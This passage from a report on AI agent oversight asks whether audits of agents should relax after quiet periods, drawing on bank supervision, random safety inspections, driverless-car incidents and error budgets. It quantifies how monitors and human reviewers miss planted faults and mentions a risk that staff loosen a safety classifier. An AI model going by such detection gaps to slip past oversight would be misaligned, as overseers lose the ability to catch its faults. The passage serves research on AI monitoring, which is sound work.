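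In September 2026 regulators widened the second of these options by doubling the asset limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Banks must still be well managed and well capitalised, and regulators will keep monitoring them remotely between visits. Under the earlier limit, the OCC, which supervises national banks, also excluded any bank that had changed owners in the past 12 months, and it could examine a bank more often. Excluding banks with new owners is much like restarting an agent's record after a model update. The rule also relies on examiners' findings about how a bank is run, which are better evidence than the fact that it hasn't failed yet.

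### Long calm in 60 countries

One crisis after one calm decade could be a coincidence. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) examined whether crises tended to follow calm periods in 60 countries, using up to 211 years of data covering 259 banking crises. They measured volatility, which is how much a country's share prices moved from month to month within a year. For each year, they estimated the country's normal volatility at the time using only earlier data, then measured how far actual volatility was above or below it.

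Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility didn't. The effect was strongest after five years of calm, when volatility 1% further below its trend was associated with a 1.01% higher probability of a crisis. More recent data, for 37 and 31 countries, suggest this is because lending grew too fast and financial firms borrowed more relative to their own money after long calm periods, as Minsky's theory predicts.

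The study concerns lenders and investors who relaxed by themselves, and it doesn't show that anyone cut back on inspections. Other features of long booms could also contribute to both the calm and the crisis. The link between the two was weaker before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less. Still, the study is a reason to be more suspicious of a fifth quiet year than of the first, whereas a rule based on clean records relaxes oversight further with each quiet year.

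### When the supervisors resigned

To isolate the effect of less checking, researchers need a cut unrelated to the past record. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found such a cut among savings and loan associations, or thrifts, lenders that traditionally specialised in home loans.

In September 1983, the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 supervision staff quit. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 thrifts. In later years, a supervisor normally handled at most three. The number of examinations also fell by 28%, and many took part of a day instead of several days.

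Normal supervision didn't return for about two years. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same regulations. They looked at how the difference between the two groups changed after the move:

- **Risky property investments** grew by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more as a share of assets, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985.
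- **Total assets** grew 15% to 21% more.
- **Reported capital** rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more as a share of assets.
- **Core capital**, which leaves out items that thrifts could use to flatter their accounts, fell by about 1 point.

By the headline capital figure alone, the unsupervised thrifts appeared to have become safer. But the extra risk was large relative to thrifts' core capital, which averaged less than 1% of assets at the time. Losing a seventh of an extra 7% in risky investments could have wiped that capital out.

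Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they left out Texas and when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. This makes it less likely that oil prices explain the result, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. The thrifts also stopped adding risk once supervisors from other districts arrived in early 1986. That year's six-week inspection campaign led to many enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals. The refund agent's reviewers would find a similar backlog when they went back to checking everything.

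Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that risk and failure were linked in this district as they were in others. Failures also cost more there than elsewhere, by about 30% of a failed thrift's assets, partly because nobody closed insolvent thrifts promptly. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

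### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The benefits seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

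In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the study to a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's reviewers were more cautious and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the inspection agency had randomly chosen firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The reviewers were right to mark the study down for this, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

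This study is about adding checks, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a regulator removes them. It shows that a check can lower the true incident rate as well as measure it. If removing checks has the opposite effect, skipping an inspection can raise the incident rate even when the inspector would have found nothing dramatic.

The choice of data mattered as much as the choice of workplaces. Employers keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often find these incomplete and order employers to improve them. An inspection can therefore raise the number of recorded injuries while real injuries fall. Levine and colleagues avoided this by using insurance claims, which inspections don't affect in the same way. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.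 A rule based on those logs would have tightened oversight of factories that had only begun to report injuries more honestly.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs also resemble promotion for a clean record, because member companies are exempt from routine inspections. Members' injury rates are far below average, but Levine points out that a low rate is a condition for joining and staying in, so their rates would look good even if the scheme had no effect. Some companies meet that condition partly by luck, while less lucky ones are kept out.

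The same problem affects promotions for AI agents. Suppose a company runs 100 equally reliable refund agents, and reviewers record an average of three incidents per agent each month. In any month, about five agents will have a clean record by chance, and about eight will have six or more incidents. If the company relaxes oversight of the five and tightens it for the eight, both groups will probably average about three incidents per agent the next month. The promoted agents will seem to have become less reliable, and the tighter oversight will seem to have worked. Levine notes that workplace injuries also usually fall soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector comes.

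### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems that have moved from close supervision to none on public roads. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long a clean record would have to be to justify this. The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. No company could wait that long, so developers and regulators had to relax supervision on weaker evidence.

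Uber at first put two people in each of its self-driving test cars, then cut this to one. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber rarely reviewed video of its operators, though it could have, and that removing the second person had made this weak oversight worse. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency.

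Uber had used the second person largely to record how the car performed, so cutting that role looks more like a way to save money than a response to good driving. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again. One death isn't enough evidence to tell how much safer two operators would have been, but the second person also checked on the first, which is easy to overlook when the job is described only as note-taking.

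California gives permits for self-driving cars in stages, starting with tests that have a safety driver, then tests without one, then public use. In August 2023, a state commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, less than eleven weeks after the commission's vote, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

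The permit system responded quickly, but it depended on evidence from the company under review. In California, other people had seen the crash, and officials could ask for the video. A company that relies on a supplier to report incidents involving the supplier's own agent may never learn that an incident happened.

Waymo received the same permission on the same day and kept it. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable conditions. This is good evidence that a company can remove the driver and improve safety, though Waymo did the study itself. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so zero deaths would have been unsurprising even at the human rate.

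Changes in reporting rules can also make a record look better. In June 2025 the federal road safety agency narrowed its crash-reporting order, so companies no longer had to report some less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The number of reported crashes could then fall even if the cars drove no differently. Anyone comparing the years before and after would have to remove crashes of that kind from the earlier figures.

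### What these cases can show about AI agents

The thrifts and the California workplaces have the best comparison groups, but a good record did not cause the change in checking in either case.

| Case | What changed | Was a good record the reason? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, 1996 | Most banks stopped paying premiums | Yes | None |
| Bank examinations, from 2002 | Well-rated banks got lighter examinations | Yes | None |
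| Thrifts, 1983 | Most supervisors quit | No, their office moved | Thrifts in other districts |
| California workplaces, 1996–2006 | The agency added inspections at random | No | Similar workplaces |
| Uber, before 2018 | One operator instead of two | Probably not | None |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Two companies got wider permits | Partly | One company kept its permit |

The evidence that less checking does harm is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about cutting checks after a good record is mostly anecdotal. The effects may differ a lot, because the thrifts lost their supervisors whether or not they were sound, while a company that relaxes oversight of its best agents is at least trying to choose the safer ones. If the agents' records are informative, as bank ratings were, the harm should be smaller than it was for the thrifts.

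Thrift owners also had reasons to take advantage of the gap in supervision, because they could grow quickly and keep the profits while the government insured their deposits. A refund agent with an ordinary fault has no such motive, so the surge in risky lending is a poor guide to what it would do. The slow closures are a better guide. Insolvent thrifts stayed open and lost more money because nobody was there to notice, and a faulty agent would also keep running and losing money.

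Like a newly promoted agent, the thrifts also lost supervision soon after they took up unfamiliar work. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed them to make kinds of loans that most of their managers knew little about.

Companies that use agents could produce the missing evidence much faster than bank regulators could. Suppose a company has 40 kinds of refund with equally good records. It could cut the audit rate for 20 of them, chosen at random, and keep the rate the same for the other 20. After three months, reviewers who didn't know which group a refund came from would check the same number of randomly chosen past refunds of each kind. If the two groups had similar error rates, the cut probably did little harm over that period, at least for errors common enough to show up in the sample.

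## Designs that relax without hiding risk

A company could use the experiment with 40 kinds of refund to learn whether one particular cut in audits did harm. Most companies will relax oversight without running a similar experiment, so they need rules that limit the damage when a clean record is misleading. Some of these rules keep evidence coming in when few incidents are observed, and others limit how much a company can lose if the evidence is wrong.

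### Audit floors

In the latent-fault illustration, the refund agent's company cut its audit rate by 10% after every quiet period. Suppose it keeps that rule but sets an audit floor of 20%, a minimum that applies no matter how clean the record is. The floor takes effect after nine quiet periods.

| Quiet periods so far | Latent faults, no floor | Latent faults, 20% floor | Found per period, no floor | Found per period, 20% floor |
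|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 27.5 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With the floor, the stock levels off at 10. Reviewers then cover two of the ten faults each period and remove one, which is also the number that arrives. Without a floor, the audit rate keeps falling and the stock never levels off. In general:

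highest stock of faults = new faults per period / (audit floor × share of covered faults removed)

Ten faults is still two and a half times the starting number, and the chance of an incident in any period rises from about 4% to about 10%. A floor of 40% would hold the number of faults at five. Over the first 20 periods, the 20% floor requires about a fifth more checks than the same rule without a floor, but slightly more than half as many as auditing at 50% throughout.

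The review floor matters most when few incidents are observed, but that is also when it looks most wasteful, so the manager who pays for the reviewers probably shouldn't be able to lower it. The floor should also apply to each kind of work separately, or the company could meet it by checking only easy refunds. Anytime-valid auditing already needs a minimum audit probability for every action.

### Planting faults to test the checkers

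The ceiling of 10 assumes that reviewers remove half of the faults they cover. If their attention faded and they removed only a quarter, the ceiling would double to 20. Seeded tests can detect such a decline, and they give the company the detection probability it needs to adjust a clean record for missed faults.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 real refunds a week, and the company adds ten harmless fakes each week. After ten weeks, the reviewers have found nothing wrong in 10,000 real refunds and have caught 60 of the 100 fakes. With a detection probability of 60%, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/(10,000 × 0.6), or 0.05%, instead of the 0.03% that perfect detection would give. But the 60% is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 51%, which raises the bound to about 0.06%. If reviewers had caught six of only ten fakes, the detection probability could be as low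 as 30%, and the bound would be 0.1%. These last two bounds each combine two 95% limits, so each has an overall confidence of at least 90%.

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so officers encounter targets more often and get regular feedback. At many airports, officers who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they screen again. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. But when 51 officers there rated 600 of the pictures, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Pictures were much more convincing when the item was inside a bag than when it was among loose things in a tray.

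Fakes that reviewers can recognise as fake make detection look better than it is. If the refund reviewers spotted a third of the fakes because they looked fake, their 60% score would mean they caught only 40% of the convincing ones, and the bound on the incident rate would be 0.075%.

Even convincing fakes may be easier to catch than the work of someone trying to hide it. *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites an ABC News report that undercover agents got fake weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure isn't comparable with the 88%, because it comes from another country and tests the whole checkpoint, but it is a reason not to assume that reviewers who catch planted arithmetic mistakes would also catch a professional fraudster.

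Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty. Analysts usually know when a case is a test, which may inflate their accuracy (*Blind testing in firearms*). The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore creates test cases that look like real ones and submits them through the normal channels (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Disguise may matter less for routine measurements. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared open tests with disguised ones and found that most differences in performance were too small to matter clinically.

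In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout agents' work and report the share that goes undetected after automatic monitoring and human review. If a monitor flags 90% of the flaws and reviewers recognise 60% of the flagged ones, together they catch 54%, provided nobody looks at unflagged work. Companies have tested such monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who check what the monitors flag.

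Planted faults can also show where checking fails. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, reviewers' extra checks produced evidence that could have revealed the silent defect in 35 of the 71 cases, but reviewers fixed only 28. Better tests would help reviewers who never produced the evidence, while those who had it but did not fix the defect needed to interpret it correctly. However, tests with planted faults do not measure whether reviewers would detect a fault that nobody has thought to plant.

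### Triggers and limits

A second trigger, based on readiness itself instead of sudden drops in it, would let TRAP respond to a slow decline. After three readings in a row more than 0.05 below the bottom of an agent's current level, TRAP could demote the agent straight to the level its latest reading maps to. In the earlier example of a slow decline, the agent would fall to level 2 at interval 5 and level 1 at interval 11. Its level would be too high in 6 of the 12 intervals, compared with 10 under TRAP alone, and never by more than one step. A sudden collapse would still demote it immediately. However, some agents would lose permissions because of low readings that occurred by chance, and nobody has tested this combination of triggers.

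Near misses can trigger a demotion before anyone is hurt. Since about one dangerous command gets past Anthropic's classifier for every eight it blocks, a company using the classifier could count eight blocks in a month as one incident. Someone would have to confirm that the blocked commands were dangerous, because many false alarms would otherwise get good agents demoted. Staff might also be tempted to make the classifier more lenient to keep the count down.

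A count of incidents also doesn't reflect their size. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a rule from software operations that could help. A team has an allowance of errors for each four-week period. If one incident uses more than 20% of the allowance, the team must investigate and commit to at least one top-priority fix, even if its total errors are well within the allowance. Under this rule, with a monthly limit of $10,000 on mistaken refunds, a single $3,000 mistake would require an investigation.

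A limit on the damage an agent can do works even when no warning comes. In the earlier example, dropping the clerk's approval saved $500,000 per million refunds but added $2.5 million in expected losses from a rare $5 million fraud. If the payment software refuses any refund above $5,000 without a clerk's approval, the fraud can take at most $5,000 per request, so dropping approval for the smaller refunds adds an expected loss of about $2,500 per million. Such frauds could become nearly 200 times as common before they wiped out the savings.

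The company therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of a rate that would take years to measure. But criminals could split a large fraud into many small requests, so the company should also limit total payments across all copies of the agent. For a leak of customer data, which has no obvious dollar value, it could limit how many records the agent may read in an hour. These limits protect the company only while they stay fixed. If managers raise them after every quarter with few observed incidents, the limits become another permission that depends on the incident record.

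### Permissions that expire

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes giving each permission an expiry date, whereas a standing permission normally lasts until someone remembers to remove it. It uses a table with one row for each kind of security work that an AI agent does. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can stop or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and which events trigger a review of the permission. An agent that removes scam emails might read every mailbox without approval but need approval to delete messages, because it could delete a genuine email by mistake.

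The refund agent's permission to pay up to $500 alone might expire after 90 days, or immediately if the model, the refund policy or the range of products changed. The agent would then drop back one level and keep working. To renew the permission, the company would need new evidence. If reviewers recognise 60% of incidents, 500 random checks that find no incidents rule out an incident rate above 1%. At 1,000 checks a week, that takes a few days. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 50,000 checks, or nearly a year. A company that updates its model every few months could not gather that much evidence on a single version, so it would have to rely mainly on limiting the damage from rare failures.

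Renewals can also become a formality. A company with 200 permissions on 90-day terms would have about 16 to renew each week, and the people who approve 97% of permission prompts might approve these just as readily. A model update would reopen all 200 on the same day. It would make sense to start with the permissions that could do the most damage and leave the rest at the lower level until reviewers get to them.

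### Safeguards from finance

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel III international banking standards introduced a countercyclical capital buffer, which requires banks to hold more of their own money when lending grows unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) explains that regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as a reference. This gap is how far the ratio of lending to GDP is above its trend. Regulators must respond to this figure publicly, but they make the final decision on the size of the buffer.

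This signal, unlike a count of failures, can rise while everything seems to be going well. An equivalent rule for the refund agent would respond to the number and value of unreviewed refunds. For example, the company might add five percentage points to the audit rate whenever their total value rose 20% above trend, even if the incident log was empty.

A company can build up spare reviewing capacity in quiet periods, perhaps by training staff who normally do other work, just as banks build up a buffer to use in a crisis. Audits shouldn't serve as that buffer, because a company shouldn't cut them after an incident. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags and reviewers can handle 50 a week, so clearing them would take almost two years.

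Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, have a similar problem with margin, the collateral they collect in case a trader can't pay. They base it partly on how much prices have moved recently, so it falls in calm markets and jumps in rough ones. In one example from the Bank of England paper *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, the highest margin on an unchanged portfolio over four years was about 2.3 times the lowest.

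European rules therefore require a clearing house to use at least one of three safeguards set out in *Chapter VI Margins (Article 41 of Regulation (EU) No 648/2012)*. The table turns each safeguard into an audit rule. It assumes that the recent record alone would justify an audit rate of 6% after 20 quiet periods, that the worst period on record justified 50%, and that the long-run record justifies 20%.

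| Margin rule | Equivalent audit rule | Audit rate after 20 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| Add at least 25% to the calculated margin, and let this extra run down when calculated margins rise sharply | Audit 25% more than the recent record justifies | 7.6%, and still falling |
| Give stressed periods at least 25% of the weight | Base a quarter of the audit rate on the worst period | 17%, and never below 12.5% |
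| Never go below the margin that ten years of data would give | Never audit less than the long-run record justifies | 20% |

The first rule does little against latent faults, because a buffer set at 25% of calculated margins shrinks when those margins do. It is better at softening a sudden increase, but not a large one. If calculated margins rise 2.3-fold, the buffer covers less than a fifth of the rise. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed these safeguards after the turmoil of March and April 2020, although European clearing houses had performed well overall, according to its *Consultation paper on review of EMIR RTS on APC margin measures* (2022). In its revised proposal, ESMA acknowledged that price or margin changes can exceed the buffer, according to the trade publication PostTrade 360.

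The other two rules work as audit floors, and they give the company a reason for choosing a particular number. But a new agent has no worst period on record and far less than ten years of data, so the company would have to use data from earlier versions or similar agents. Even a ten-year window eventually drops the last crisis, which might be the only bad period in it after a long calm.

### Tightening when capabilities surge

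Mehta proposes a countercyclical system for the AI models that leading developers use inside their own companies. Requirements such as independent audits, isolation from networks and limits on the speed of deployment would tighten when AI capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. A Capability Surge Index would measure the pace of progress over weeks or a few quarters. If a model crossed a preset threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities, controls could tighten without waiting for the index.

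"Calm" here means slow progress, so a year without incidents wouldn't relax oversight if capabilities were surging. But faults that appeared during a surge don't disappear when it ends. Suppose three new faults appear per period during a surge and the company audits at 50%, so the number of remaining faults settles at 12. The surge ends, arrivals fall to one per period, and the company immediately cuts its audit rate to 20%. Ten periods later, there are still almost 11 faults. If it had kept the rate at 50%, there would be between four and five. It would be safer to keep the higher rate until audits showed that the backlog was gone.

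The index could also miss growing dependence on AI across the whole industry, which is the kind of shared risk the proposal is meant to detect. Its main component multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach. Mehta defines reach relative to the most widely deployed model, so if every developer doubled the number of people and systems that depend on its models, no reach score would change. The index also includes benchmark results, but these measure only what models can do. Adding an absolute measure of reach would help.

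Mehta argues that rules that relax in calmer periods are more likely to survive politically than rules that only tighten. That is plausible, given how quickly Congress stopped charging most banks for deposit insurance once the fund had recovered. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and Mehta concedes that its measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend to everyone in a crisis, so more depends on the safeguards already in place.

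### Error budgets and planned outages

Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a rule software engineers have long used to allow more risk while failures are few. Managers set a target for a service, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, so a service with a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Under Thurgood's example policy, developers who have exceeded the budget must halt all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Developers close to the limit also have a reason to ask for more testing, because exceeding it could delay their next launch.

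This rule loosens when failures are rare, but it has advantages over most rules for agents. Monitoring covers all requests, and failed requests are usually obvious. Stopping releases also addresses a major cause of failures, since changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. And because the budget covers only the last four weeks, a year without failures allows no more freedom than four weeks without them, whereas a running average of risk would keep falling all year.

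An error budget for the refund agent would have to allow for mistakes that nobody finds. If the agent handles 40,000 refunds in four weeks and the target is 99.9%, the budget is 40 errors. If the agent made all 40, reviewers who audit 10% of refunds and catch 60% of the errors in them would log only 2.4 on average. There is about a 9% chance that they would log none, in which case the company would think the whole budget was still available. The budget would also have to account for how much harm each error does. Google contrasts an app that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, which might do far more damage with the same number of errors.

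Stopping all releases can create a backlog. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and some will almost inevitably break things when releases resume. The refund agent's company could have the same problem if it saved up three months of policy changes and gave them all to the agent at once. Slowing changes when the budget runs low may be safer than stopping them all once it is gone.

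Chubby, an internal Google system that helps other programs coordinate, failed so rarely that engineers built programs that couldn't work without it. If Chubby had not failed enough on its own in a quarter, engineers shut it down deliberately, which exposed hidden dependencies when people were ready for them. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends such planned outages to keep users from relying on more than a service promises.

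Planned outages are countercyclical, because a quarter with few incidents leads to a test. The company using the refund agent could switch it off for one afternoon a month and have clerks process refunds by hand. Some customers would wait longer, but the clerks would keep their skills and the company would learn whether it could manage without the agent. It wouldn't learn whether the agent's refunds were correct, so a planned outage can't replace an audit.

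### Is permanent checking a waste of attention?

Most of these safeguards take up reviewers' time, and the largest AI companies have very little of it per action. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50. A 20% floor would mean reading at least 10 million a week. At that scale, only automatic monitors can cover most of the work, and the floor for human review has to be a number of checks instead of a percentage.

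Fifty random checks a week would reveal common problems but not rare ones. Even if perfect reviewers found nothing for a year, they could rule out only incident rates above about 0.12%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow more than 57,000 incidents a week. Anthropic's reviewers choose from transcripts that the monitors have flagged, so their findings can't show how much the monitors miss.

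Seeded tests use reviewers' attention more efficiently than random checks do. If one action in 1,000 is an incident, a reviewer must read about 1,000 real actions to find one, whereas every planted fault tests whether she would recognise an incident. But the tests measure the reviewers and monitors, so the company still needs some random checks to learn about the agent. Damage limits need little attention until the agent reaches one, and a permission that expires after a model update needs no reviewer until someone wants it back.

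The choice of agent can also reduce the time people spend on review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that compared only their accuracy would have missed a saving of about a quarter of its reviewers' time.

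The objection is strongest when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. If a check costs 50 cents, one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and reviewers recognise 60% of the errors, the company spends about $830 for each error it finds, which is far too much to recover $20. Checking can still be worthwhile if the error comes from a fault that would have caused hundreds more, so reviewers need time to trace the cause as well as correct the refund.
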